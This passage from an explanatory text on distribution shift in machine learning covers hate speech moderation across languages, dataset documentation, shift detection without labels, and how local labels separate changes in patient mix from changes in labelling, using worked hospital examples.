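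The conventional classifiers were better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so human moderators could start there. Tonneau and colleagues simulated this, giving priority to tweets that were already attracting attention. With the number of moderators the company reported in 2023, this would prevent about a quarter of users' exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. The reduction was substantial in English, French and German but close to zero in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese. Detection was relatively good in Spanish and Portuguese, so the main problem there was too few moderators. Arabic had both too few moderators and weak detection, and would need at least ten times as many moderators as German for a similar result.

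Preventing 80% of exposure to hate speech would cost an estimated 1.3% of the company's annual revenue for English and $21 million a year for German. Both are well below the maximum fines under British and German law. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate speech persists because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their evidence supports this for English and German if moderators act as quickly and correctly as the simulation assumes. For all eight languages together, the cost rises to 7.9% of revenue.

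Twitter changed owners a month after the tweets appeared, and the new management cut moderation further. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking transparency rules. Its separate inquiry into how X handles illegal content was still open when the study came out.

### Languages with few resources

Tonneau and colleagues included only languages that already had a public hate speech dataset. For *Think Outside the Data*, Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025) interviewed 22 experts, most of whom worked on Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic or Quechua. These languages each have 8 million to 100 million speakers but little data for training AI.

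Some of the reported problems begin with the raters. One company had Kenyan moderators label Swahili dialects they didn't understand, partly because software for identifying languages works badly on Swahili. Other problems come from applying one country's standards in another. A Swahili researcher said that Americans use "dawg" for a friend, while calling someone a dog in Kenya is disrespectful, and that the Perspective API missed such cases because it applied American usage. A team working on Tamil found that people used "shuttlecock" as an insult for Muslim women who wear burkas, and relied on activists and survivors of harassment to recognise such coded abuse.

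Many of the experts also doubted that more data would be enough. Language models split words into pieces, usually based on how often letters occur together. In Quechua, one word can mean what takes a sentence in English. *Rimanqakuma* means "they will definitely speak", and splitting it in the wrong places breaks up the parts that carry its meaning. One linguist reported much better results after splitting words by Quechua grammar. But Telugu, which is related to Tamil, benefited greatly from the larger collection of web images and captions, so more data can help such languages even without special treatment.

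Interviews can't show how often these failures happen, and many of the models the experts named are several years old. Newer models are probably better at Swahili, but they may still miss new insults because hateful vocabulary changes. During the violence after Kenya's 2007 election, people used *madoadoa* ("spots") to stir up hatred. By the 2022 election, according to a researcher in Tanzania, they had switched to *sipangwi* ("I am not told what to do"), from a popular song. A model trained on older posts would have recognized it only as a lyric, and the researcher had no access to the new posts that would have shown the change.

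## What can be detected without local labels?

To test hospital A's model properly, hospital B would have to pay doctors to label some of its own records. It can start with cheaper checks: reading about how hospital A made its dataset, comparing the two hospitals' input data, and looking at the model's confidence scores for hospital B's patients. Any of these may give a useful warning, but even good results from all of them can't show that the model is accurate at hospital B.

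### Reading the documentation

Makers of electronic components publish a datasheet for each part, with its operating characteristics and test results. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposes the same for data and lists questions for a dataset's creators to answer. They are asked who made the dataset and for what task, and, if it is a sample, how they checked that it represents the larger population. They are also asked whether they observed the data directly or inferred it, and whether there are tasks it should not be used for.

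Bender and Friedman proposed a similar document for language datasets in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, because developers often use data from some populations to build technology for others. The latest template, in McMillan-Major and Bender's *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024), covers the raters' age, gender, ethnicity, first language and training, and the same facts about whoever wrote their instructions. Creators should also give the dates of the labelling and state what they don't know.

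Neither document comes with a list of answers that should rule a dataset out. Judging by the failures in courts, hospitals and content moderation, the following should stop a reuse, at least until someone has labelled some local cases:

- The label is a by-product of an institution's decisions, such as an arrest or an intensive care bed, and institutions in the target setting decide differently.
- The raters' instructions depend on a law, custom or clinical definition that the target setting doesn't share.
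- The label is a matter of judgement, and nobody recorded who the raters were or what their instructions said.
- The dataset lacks a category or a group of people that matters in the target setting.
- The creators advise against the intended use.

Documentation can reveal a difference in label definitions that no comparison of readings would show. For example, an analyst could learn from a note about hospital B's intensive care rule why its recorded rate of serious illness was lower.

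However, the documentation may be wrong or incomplete. Gebru and colleagues warn that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains or that its labels are valid, and that creators can't foresee every use. When they tested their questions at two American technology companies, product teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions if these were in a separate section. Documentation also often leaves out basic facts about the raters, as it did for most of the multilingual benchmarks that Uppadhyay and colleagues examined.

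### Comparing the inputs

Hospital B can also check whether its patients' readings look like hospital A's. A two-sample test measures the difference between two samples and calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if both samples came from the same distribution. If the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%, the analyst concludes that the distributions differ. The classical tests work best on one measurement at a time. The t-test compares averages, for example, and the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares whole distributions.

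Testing each measurement separately can miss a change in how they combine. Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, simulated two measurements that were unrelated in the source setting but weakly correlated in the target, though each kept the same distribution. Even with 50,000 cases from each setting, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test found no difference in either measurement. Similarly, hospital B might have the usual range of heart rates and blood pressures, but more patients with both a fast heart rate and low blood pressure, a dangerous combination.

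The classifier two-sample test can find such differences because it uses all the measurements together. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps, which would work like this for the two hospitals:

1. Take the readings of 1,000 patients from each hospital and mark each record "A" or "B". This doesn't require a doctor, because the hospitals know whose patients they are.
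2. Shuffle the 2,000 records and set half of them aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the other half to predict the hospital from the readings.
4. Measure its accuracy on the 1,000 test records.
5. Compare this with the 50% expected from guessing. If the hospitals' readings had the same distribution, accuracy would exceed 52.6% only about 5% of the time.

Analysts often use the AUROC instead of accuracy. A value near 0.5 means that the classifier can't tell the two hospitals' patients apart.

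A classifier can score near 0.5 even when the patients differ, because it may be too simple or the sample too small. Suppose its true accuracy is 55%. By Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test on 100 records would detect the difference about 26% of the time, compared with 94% for a test on 1,000. With 100,000 test records, even an accuracy of 50.3% would be statistically significant, though a difference that small may not matter. The accuracy is therefore worth checking as well as the p-value.

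The classifier can also help explain a difference, because analysts can check which readings it relies on most. They might find that hospital B's patients are older, or that hospital B records temperatures in Fahrenheit. Free software makes such comparisons easier. For example, *dashi* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2026) measures how far each hospital's data differ from the others'. It can compare inputs without labels but needs them to measure lost accuracy.

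### When a detected shift is harmless

A large difference in the inputs doesn't necessarily make a model less accurate. Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, tested a model that distinguishes tumours from normal tissue in microscope images. The images came from five hospitals. Three used the same type of scanner and served as the reference, while hospitals 4 and 5 each used a different type.

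The researchers drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from each of hospitals 4 and 5. They used several statistical distances to measure how far each batch was from the reference images, and divided each distance by the normal variation among batches of reference images.

| | Hospital 4 | Hospital 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Input shift (two measures, MMD and Wasserstein distance) | About 25 times normal | About 25 times normal |
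| Input shift (Mahalanobis distance) | About 130 times normal | About 270 times normal |
| Change in the model's AUROC | −0.23 to −0.25 | +0.03 to +0.06 |
| Change in the model's average confidence | −0.05 to −0.06 | +0.09 to +0.12 |

A simple classifier could also easily tell either hospital's images from the reference images. But the model became much less accurate only at hospital 4. At hospital 5, where one measure of input shift was twice as large, the model was slightly more accurate than on the reference images. The input tests detected that the images had changed, but not which hospital would see a drop in accuracy. This evidence covers only one model and two new hospitals, since the 20 batches from each hospital are not independent tests.

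*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) examined eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each case, the models gave a set of possible answers that was supposed to include the correct one 90% of the time. Three standard tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the share of sets that included the correct answer fell by 77.1 percentage points in one task and by only 0.1 in another. The size of the detected shift was barely related to the size of this fall (the correlation was at most 0.19). How heavily a model relied on its single most important input was a better predictor of the fall, though it worked much less well for some other types of model.

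A shift can be harmless because it affects an input the model ignores. To account for this, Mougan and colleagues compare how much each input contributes to the model's predictions in the two settings, instead of comparing the inputs themselves. An ignored input contributes nothing in either setting, so a change in it doesn't cause a false alarm. The comparison shows whether the model is behaving differently, but not whether it is making more mistakes.

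### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

In the pathology study, the model's confidence was a better indicator of drops in accuracy than the input tests were. Guan and Zhou measured the average distance of its predicted probabilities from 0.5, and this distance fell only at the hospital where the model became less accurate.

Other methods estimate accuracy from the model's confidence. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose one called average thresholded confidence. Suppose the triage model correctly classifies 88% of hospital A's labelled test records. The analyst finds the confidence level that 88% of those records exceed, say 0.7. If the model's confidence exceeds 0.7 for only 80% of hospital B's patients, the method estimates the model's accuracy at hospital B to be 80%.

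The method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. The tests included corrupted photographs, new versions of existing datasets, and subtypes of objects that the models had not seen in training. In most such tests, the correct label stays the same when the setting changes, as when a photograph of a dog is blurred.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model on labelled source data to predict where the first will make large errors. They then monitor the share of new cases that the second model flags and raise an alarm if it rises too far. In one set of experiments, they left certain groups out of the first model's training data and then gradually reintroduced them. The second model was poor at predicting the size of an error, but it caught between 40% and 90% of the large errors, and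 usually less than a quarter of its flags were wrong.

Guaranteeing few false alarms requires assuming that cases the second model wrongly flags don't become more common in the new data. Catching a real problem also requires assuming that the second model still recognises the first one's errors. The second model learned what an error looks like from the source setting's labels, so it can't recognise an error that exists only under the target setting's rules.

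### The same data can fit different assumptions

Garg and colleagues prove that no method can estimate the accuracy of an arbitrary model without assumptions about how the settings differ. Together with the labelled source data and unlabelled target data, the assumptions must leave only one possibility for P(Y|X), the chance of each label given the inputs, in the target setting. Assuming covariate shift does this if every kind of case in the target also occurs in the source. Assuming prevalence shift is another way to do it. But both assumptions can fit the same data and give different answers.

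Suppose the triage model uses a single yes-or-no sign and flags everyone who has it. At hospital A, 240 of every 1,000 patients have the sign, and 160 of those are seriously ill. At hospital B, only 114 of every 1,000 have it, and nobody has labelled them.

- Under covariate shift, a patient with the sign is as likely to be ill as at hospital A. About 76 of the 114 flagged patients are ill, for a PPV of 67%.
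- Under prevalence shift, the sign is as common among ill patients as at hospital A (80%), and as common among the others (10%). Only 2% of hospital B's patients can then be ill, so 16 of the 114 flagged patients are ill, for a PPV of 14%.

Hospital B's unlabelled records fit both cases equally well. The model's overall accuracy is also similar in the two cases (about 92% and 90%), so even a good estimate of accuracy would be little help to the nurse responding to the flags.

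*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when an analyst picks the wrong assumption. It uses a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. In one simulation, less active customers became more common. In another, customers behaved as before, but a software fault recorded half of them as having no activity.

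The researchers compared two ways of estimating the model's F1 score. Importance weighting gives more weight to source cases that resemble the new ones, and assumes that customers with the same recorded activity are equally likely to leave. Optimal transport matches new cases with source cases and copies their labels, assuming that only the recorded inputs have changed. The table shows how far each method's estimates were from the true F1 score, on average.

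| What changed | Assuming no change in F1 | Importance weighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers became less active | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Activity went unrecorded | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well when its assumption was true, but otherwise did worse than assuming nothing had changed. Neither helped when both changes happened at once. Leest and colleagues recommend monitoring the software that records the data, so analysts know which change has occurred.

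### A limit on what unlabelled data can show

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a formula that shows what is missing. For yes-or-no labels and any model from a given family, such as all the models that one training method could produce,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

- The source error and target error are the shares of cases that the model gets wrong in each setting.
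- d measures how much the inputs differ. Any two models in the family disagree with each other on some share of the source cases and some share of the target cases. ½d is the largest gap between those shares for any pair of models. It is 0 if the inputs have the same distribution and can't exceed 1.
- λ is the lowest combined error that any one model in the family can reach, adding its source error to its target error.

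When analysts estimate d from a limited sample, the formula has a further term, which shrinks as the sample grows.

The proof compares hospital A's model with a compromise model, the one whose errors at the two hospitals add up to λ. At hospital B, the error of hospital A's model is at most the compromise model's error plus the share of patients on whom the two models disagree. That share is at most ½d larger than at hospital A, where it is at most the sum of the two models' errors, because at least one model is wrong whenever they disagree. So the error of hospital A's model at hospital B is at most its error at hospital A plus ½d plus λ.

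Hospital A can measure the source error with its own labels. Analysts can estimate d from unlabelled data by training classifiers to tell source cases from target cases, much as in the classifier two-sample test. But λ includes an error at hospital B, which nobody can calculate without the correct labels there.

Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling rules to differ little between settings in practice. They give the example of adapting a spam filter to a new user, which should work if people generally agree about what is spam. They write that when λ is large, no model does well in both settings, so training on source data alone can't be expected to produce a good model for the target.

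People agree less about what is offensive. Suppose that users in two countries post identical comments, but the two countries' raters label 30% of them differently. A model that reproduces the first country's labels perfectly has a source error of 0, and d is also 0 because the comments are identical. A two-sample test finds no real difference, and the model's confidence is the same in both countries, but the model is wrong about 30% of the comments in the second country.

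λ accounts for the whole 30%. For each disputed comment, either answer is wrong in one of the countries, so no model that sees only the comments can have a combined error below 30%. If the second country's raters had agreed with the first's about everything, λ and the target error would both have been 0, but the unlabelled comments would have been the same. Therefore, no test that uses only those comments and the first country's labels can distinguish the two situations, however much data or computing power it has.

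*On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes a version of the formula that replaces λ with the error of one setting's labelling rule when applied in the other. In the example, that error is also 30%, and measuring it still requires labels from both countries. Transforming the inputs so that the two settings look more alike can reduce the divergence, but this may not be enough if no model does well in both settings (*A survey on domain adaptation theory*, 2020).

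The formula also gives only an upper limit on the error, so a large d doesn't mean the model will fail. If a classifier can tell the two settings apart perfectly, ½d can be close to 1, and the formula allows any error up to 100%. In the pathology study, Hospital 5 had a large input shift but no loss of accuracy.

Hospital B could adjust the model using only its unlabelled records, for example by giving more weight to hospital A's patients who resemble its own, but this can be risky. In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben David, Lu and colleagues (2010) prove that two problems can look identical without target labels, even though reweighting greatly improves the model in one and makes it much worse in the other. They also show that the covariate shift assumption alone doesn't guarantee success. The inputs must also be similar, and some model must do well in both settings.

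In the two-country example, a data statement would have shown that all the raters came from the first country, which could have served as a warning that the statistical tests could not give. It would not have shown whether people in the second country disagreed about 30% of the comments or none of them.

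## How do local labels show a failure and its cause?

Hospital B can find out how often the model is wrong there by paying doctors to label some of its unlabelled records. But the error rate alone doesn't show whether the errors occur because hospital B has different patients or because it uses the words "seriously ill" differently.

Two checklists based on surveys of experts can help. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a study of a medical prediction model should report. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging such a study, 18 of them about how researchers tested the model. It separates risk of bias from applicability. A study has a high risk of bias if its reported performance is likely to be wrong for the population it was meant to cover. It has poor applicability if its patients, inputs or outcome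 don't match the reader's intended use. Hospital A's own test could therefore be free of bias and still be of little use to hospital B.

### Choosing the threshold and the patients

Hospital B should first write down what the model is for, which outcome it should predict and how far ahead, and the threshold at which a nurse will act. If analysts choose the threshold after seeing the results, they will tend to pick one that happens to suit the test patients, and the model will do worse on later patients.

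They should then sample patients like those the model will be used on, whether or not the model flags them. Labelling only the flagged patients would give the PPV but not the sensitivity, because nobody would find the cases the model missed.

Serious illness is rare at hospital B (2% of arrivals), so a random sample of 1,000 patients would include only about 20 seriously ill people. Analysts could include more by building a sample in which half the patients are ill, but this would inflate the PPV. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90, the PPV would be 89% in that sample, compared with 14% among all arrivals. PROBAST+AI therefore includes a question about whether researchers who artificially balanced their training data tested the model on data they had left unbalanced.

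A sounder shortcut is to label a larger share of the flagged patients and then weight the results back to the true proportions. This measures PPV well but sensitivity poorly. The model flags 114 of every 1,000 arrivals at hospital B. If doctors label 500 flagged and 500 unflagged patients, they should find about 70 seriously ill patients among the flagged and two among the unflagged. The estimated sensitivity would be 82% with two missed cases, but 64% with five.

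### Labelling cases from both hospitals

The doctors who label the sample shouldn't see the model's scores, because the scores could influence their labels. PROBAST+AI has a stricter criterion, which is whether people determined the outcome without knowing the model's inputs. That is possible for an outcome such as death, but a doctor can't judge whether someone was seriously ill without looking at inputs such as temperature and blood pressure. Running the model silently during the test also prevents its alerts from changing the patients' treatment, and therefore their labels.

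The same doctors should label some of hospital A's records as well, mixed in with their own and with the hospital names and original labels removed. Take the 100 patients at each hospital who had identical readings, and suppose that hospital A's doctors labelled 40 of theirs seriously ill while hospital B's doctors labelled 20 of theirs. Hospital B's doctors now label hospital A's 100 records:

- If they mark 40 as seriously ill, they are using hospital A's standard, and patients with these readings really do fare better at hospital B.
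- If they mark 20, the whole gap comes from a stricter standard at hospital B.
- If they mark 30, half of the gap comes from the standard and half from the patients.

Hospital B should also compare its doctors' labels with its database. The doctors would mark 40 of their 100 patients as seriously ill, but the database, under the intensive care rule, would record only 20. This difference would reveal the shortage of beds.

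Several doctors should label some of the same records to measure how often individual doctors disagree. A gap between the hospitals is evidence of different standards only if it is larger than that ordinary disagreement. Hospital B's doctors may also misread unfamiliar abbreviations in hospital A's notes. Having hospital A's doctors label some of hospital B's records can help check for this.

### Measuring the results

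The analysts can now measure the model's AUROC and calibration, and its sensitivity and PPV at the chosen threshold. Collins and colleagues recommend judging calibration from a graph of predicted risks against observed frequencies, because a model can be right on average while overestimating low risks and underestimating high ones.

PROBAST+AI also mentions net benefit, which combines true and false alarms in one number. Analysts divide the number of false alarms by the number the hospital would accept for each true case, then subtract the result from the number of true alarms. At hospital B, the model produces 16 true alarms and 98 false ones per 1,000 patients. If the hospital would accept nine false alarms per true case, the net benefit is 16 − 98/9, or about 5 per 1,000. If it would accept only four, the net benefit is 16 − 98/4, or −8.5 per 1,000, and the hospital would do better to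 ignore the model.

The analysts should repeat these calculations for patient groups chosen in advance, such as those defined by age or language. In the Nigerian test of a maternal risk model, the average did not show that the model might be useless for women with high blood glucose.

### How many labelled cases are enough?

A common rule is to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites a textbook author's preference for more than 250 of each. Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on the model and on how widely its predictions vary.

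Small samples can lead a hospital to reject a perfectly calibrated model. One simulation of 100 studies, each with 100 patients, used a model that predicts which COVID-19 patients will deteriorate in hospital. Every predicted risk was correct in the simulated population, but among patients with a predicted risk below 5%, the observed rate still ranged from about 0% to 30% across the studies.

Riley and colleagues then calculated how many patients a new test of the COVID-19 model would need. They assumed that 43% of patients would deteriorate and that the AUROC was 0.77.

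| What the test should measure precisely | Patients needed |
|---|---|
| AUROC | 347 |
| Net benefit at a threshold of 30% | 407 |
| Whether the total number of cases matches the predictions | 423 |
| Calibration slope (whether high and low risks are too extreme) | 949 |

A test of all four needs 949 patients, about 408 of whom would deteriorate. With that sample, the observed rate at most levels of predicted risk would vary between studies by about 5 to 15 percentage points. With 233 patients, enough for the 100-case rule, it would vary by 20 to 25 points. Increasing the sample to 2,137 patients would narrow the range only slightly. Riley and colleagues say the estimates should at least be precise near the thresholds that matter for decisions.

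Hospital B would need about 5,000 random patients to find even 100 who are seriously ill. If two doctors each spent five minutes on every record, they would need more than 800 hours in total. A small pilot would show whether the assumptions behind the calculation are reasonable, and its records can count towards the final sample. If the hospital can't label enough records, it should report how uncertain the results are. A confidence interval that includes both good and bad performance doesn't show that the model is safe to use.

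### Why does one good result not cover the next hospital?

Before selling a model, a developer with data from several hospitals can test how well its method works at new hospitals. In leave-one-site-out testing, the developer trains a model on data from all the hospitals but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each hospital has been left out once.

Suppose a model has AUROCs of 0.84, 0.82, 0.80, 0.78 and 0.61 at five hospitals. The average is 0.77, but a sixth hospital can't tell from this whether its own result will be closer to the first four or the fifth. The range is more informative. Real results for version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model varied by similar amounts.

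Leave-one-site-out testing can also be too optimistic. If all five hospitals define the outcome the same way, the test doesn't show how the model would perform at a hospital that defines it differently. The developer also usually trains the final model on all five hospitals, so the test evaluates the training method, not the model the sixth hospital would buy.

Jin and Rothenhäusler (2026), in *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting*, give a statistical reason why a large test at one site can't replace a test at the next. They cite several studies in which sites still differed substantially after researchers had adjusted for the recorded features of the people there. The remaining differences had no consistent direction, as if many small local factors had varied at random. In the simplest version of their model, when two sites differ only in this random way, the variance of the difference between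 their average results is

(1/n₁ + 1/n₂ + δ²) × V

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases at the two sites, V is the variance between individual cases, and δ² measures how much sites differ at random. Labelling more cases shrinks the first two terms but not the third. Suppose a model's error rate is around 20%, so that V is 0.16, and δ² is 0.01. The two error rates would typically differ by about 4.4 percentage points with 1,000 cases at each site, and still by about 4.0 with 100,000 at each.

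This model doesn't cover a hospital that labels by a different rule, because such a rule shifts the labels in one direction. A new hospital could therefore differ by more than the formula predicts.

### Dividing a rise in error between two causes

Once hospital B has labels, it can estimate how much of any extra error comes from its mix of patients and how much from a change in P(Y|X), the chance of a label given the readings. Suppose the model sees two types of case, simple and complicated.

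| Type of case | Share at source | Share at target | Error under source labels | Error under target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Complicated | 20% | 60% | 20% | 35% |

The error rate at the source is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 20% = 8%. At the target it is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 35% = 25%, a rise of 17 percentage points.

To divide the 17 points, the analyst works out what the error would be with the target's mix of cases but the source's labels: 0.4 × 5% + 0.6 × 20% = 14%. The change in the mix therefore adds 6 points (from 8% to 14%), and the change in labels adds the other 11 (from 14% to 25%). Singh and colleagues write this as

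E₁[ℓ] − E₀[ℓ] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

E₀ and E₁ are averages over the source cases and the target cases, and ℓ is the error. Z₀ and Z₁ are the error rates for a given type of case in the source and in the target. The first part is the effect of the mix of cases, and the second is the effect of the change in P(Y|X).

The 11 points could come from different labelling or from a real difference in what happens to patients. The relabelled source cases can separate these causes, which the formula can't do. If the model's error rates on hospital A's records rise from 5% and 20% to 10% and 35% when hospital B's doctors label them, labelling explains all 11 points. If the error rates stay the same, the patients' outcomes must differ. Hospital B would need to revise the labels if labelling is the cause, and might need new training data or extra inputs if outcomes differ.

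### Finding the patients most affected

The change in labels raises the error by 5 points for simple cases and by 15 for complicated ones. Real records contain far too many possible groups to check each for such differences.

Singh and colleagues designed SHIFT, a method that searches for such groups. An expert first chooses the smallest group worth worrying about and the largest rise in error that the hospital would tolerate. SHIFT then tests whether the error has risen by more than the tolerance in any group of at least the chosen size, with separate tests for changes in the mix and changes in P(Y|X). In the example, with a tolerance of 10 points and enough data, it would detect a problem with P(Y|X) because of the complicated cases.

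If the first stage detects a problem, SHIFT looks for a small set of inputs that could explain it, such as a particular diagnosis code. It tests each candidate explanation and keeps those that the data don't rule out. A small sample can't rule out many, so a hospital with few labels may be left with several wrong explanations as well as the right one. Singh and colleagues intend for a person to check the remaining explanations before changing anything.

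Lyu and colleagues developed another method, SGShift, for hospitals with few local labels. It keeps the original model and uses the local labels to learn a correction with as few inputs as possible. These are the inputs whose relationship with the label seems to have changed. In COVID-19 data, for example, the researchers used SGShift to find that respiratory failure was less strongly linked to hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared.

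### Cases found in only one setting

The two-part calculation requires an error rate for every type of case in the source. If hospital B treats children and hospital A doesn't, nobody knows how accurate the model would have been for children at hospital A. Cai and colleagues' method, DISDE, deals with this by comparing the two settings only on the types of case they share.

DISDE builds a shared mix of cases. If a type of case has share p at the source and q at the target, its weight in the shared mix is proportional to pq / (p + q). A type that is missing from either setting gets a weight of zero. In the earlier example, simple cases make up 80% of the source and 40% of the target, so they make up 64% of the shared mix, and complicated cases make up the other 36%. DISDE then moves from the source to the target in three steps.

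| Step | Error before | Error after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the source's mix to the shared mix, keeping source labels | 8.0% | 10.4% | 2.4 points |
| Change from source labels to target labels, keeping the shared mix | 10.4% | 19.0% | 8.6 points |
| Change from the shared mix to the target's mix, keeping target labels | 19.0% | 25.0% | 6.0 points |

Real records have too many inputs to be sorted into a few types, so DISDE trains a classifier to tell source records from target records, as in the classifier two-sample test. When there are equal numbers of records from each setting, DISDE weights each source record by the estimated chance that it came from the target, and each target record by the estimated chance that it came from the source, so records that clearly belong to one setting count for little.

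Cai and colleagues describe a model that predicts whether people have a job. It was right for 70% of people in West Virginia, where it was trained, but only 61% in Maryland. If the first step of this drop were the largest, retraining with more weight on West Virginians who resemble Marylanders might be enough. If the second step were large, researchers could collect new labels in Maryland or find a new input that explains the difference between the states. If the third step were the largest, they could survey the kinds of people who are rare in West Virginia.

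In the third step, all errors on hospital B's children would count as an effect of the mix, even if hospital B's doctors also label children by an unusual rule. Without comparable children at hospital A, no calculation can separate the effect of the mix from the effect of the rule.

### Dividing the blame when the order matters

The two-part calculation changed the mix first and the labels second, and its result depends on that order. If the labels changed first, the error with the source's mix and the target's labels would be 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 35% = 15%. The labels would then account for 7 points and the mix for 10, instead of 11 and 6.

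The answers differ because 4 of the 17 points arise only when both the mix of cases and the labels change. Complicated cases became more common, and their labels also changed the most. Those 4 points count toward whichever change is made second.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide a failure among its causes using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a group's winnings among its members. An analyst calculates each cause's effect in every possible order of the causes, then averages the results. The mix accounts for (6 + 10) / 2 = 8 points and the labels for (11 + 7) / 2 = 9. The number of orders to average rises from six with three causes to 120 with five.

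Averaging doesn't always give the most useful figure in practice, even though it is even-handed. Hospital B can't change who its patients are. If it removed the difference in labels, its error would fall by 11 points, from 25% to 14%, so that figure is a better guide to what it would gain than the 9-point average.

Shapley values also depend on someone correctly identifying the possible causes. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which the same rise in error has two explanations. The change may have begun with the label if the label causes the input, as an illness causes a fever, or with the input if the input causes the label. The direction of causation generally can't be determined from the data, so their method needs a causal diagram, like the one Pearl and Bareinboim use. It also requires every kind of target case to occur in the source.

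### Scanners and annotators in a study of brain lesions

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova and colleagues, 2025) used Shapley values to separate the effect of different scanners on a model's performance from that of different annotators. The data were brain scans of 53 people with multiple sclerosis from four centres. Seven annotators had outlined the lesions (areas of damage), and the model then learned to outline them.

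In one experiment, the researchers trained the model on one annotator's outlines and tested it against another's. In the other, they trained it on data from three centres and tested it on data from the fourth, which is one round of leave-one-site-out testing. The table shows how much of the change in performance the method attributed to each cause, along with the spread of the results. The Dice score measures how well two outlines overlap, and F1 combines sensitivity and positive predictive value (PPV).

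| What the researchers changed | Attributed to | Dice score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator | Annotation | 7.4% ± 8.9% | 12.8% ± 14.8% |
| Annotator | Scanning | 1.6% ± 7.1% | 5.8% ± 12.3% |
| Centre | Annotation | 2.6% ± 5.8% | 8.4% ± 9.8% |
| Centre | Scanning | 6.5% ± 9.1% | 14.2% ± 12.9% |

On average, the method attributed the failure mainly to the annotators when the annotator changed and mainly to the scanners when the centre changed. This is encouraging because it matches what the researchers had changed. But the spread is larger than the average in all but one row of F1 results and in every row of Dice scores, so the method could easily identify the wrong cause in a single comparison. The estimated effect was close to zero for some pairs of annotators and 52.6% for one pair.

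The method also attributed part of the change to scanning when only the annotator was supposed to differ. Gordaliza and colleagues suggest that the annotators may have labelled different subsets of the scans, or that their habits changed over time. The result could also be an error in the method, which they have not yet tested on artificial data where the right answer is known exactly. Because the second experiment left out only one centre, it can't show how much scanners matter in general.

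The study shows why the right repair depends on the cause. Agreeing on how to outline a lesion would help in the first experiment, and making the scans look more alike would help in the second. If a hospital's outlining and scans both differed, it would need local labels to know which problem to fix first.

### Which kind of shift is most common in tables of data?

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, applied DISDE to tabular data, which is data in rows and columns, such as census records. They found 169 pairs of settings where moving a model from one to the other lowered its accuracy by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these pairs, a change in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the drop, though the paper's introduction gives the share as 80%. The table shows some of their examples, including two with smaller contributions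 from P(Y|X).

| Data and change of setting | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to P(Y\|X) |
|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Income, California to South Dakota | 9.9 | 65% |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people (artificial) | 11.2 | 0% |

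These results are good evidence that P(Y|X) often changes when such models move between places, but they don't show that this change causes 87% of failures everywhere. The pairs come from only five datasets, three of them drawn from the US census. The 87% also covers only pairs with a large drop in accuracy, and the split depends on DISDE and on one type of model.

They also don't show that labels often change meaning. Liu and colleagues suspect that the main cause is missing inputs. When they added how well people speak English to the income data, the drop in accuracy from California to Puerto Rico shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Accuracy barely changed in California but rose from 71% to 80% in Puerto Rico. Much of what looked like concept shift was therefore a difference between people that the original inputs didn't record. Liu and colleagues present this as an illustration, not a rigorous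 analysis, but it suggests looking for a missing input before collecting thousands of new labels.

They expect changes in P(Y|X) to be rarer for images and text, because people label these from the same pixels or words that the model receives. This reasoning holds only if people in different places would give the same item the same label. That assumption is reasonable for photographs of dogs, but the studies of offensive comments and brain lesions show that it can fail.

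In *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023) tested 19 types of model on 15 tasks. They found that accuracy fell most where P(Y), the share of cases with each label, had changed most between the source and target data. A model's accuracy on the source data and the change in P(Y) together explained 99% of the variation in its accuracy on the target data.

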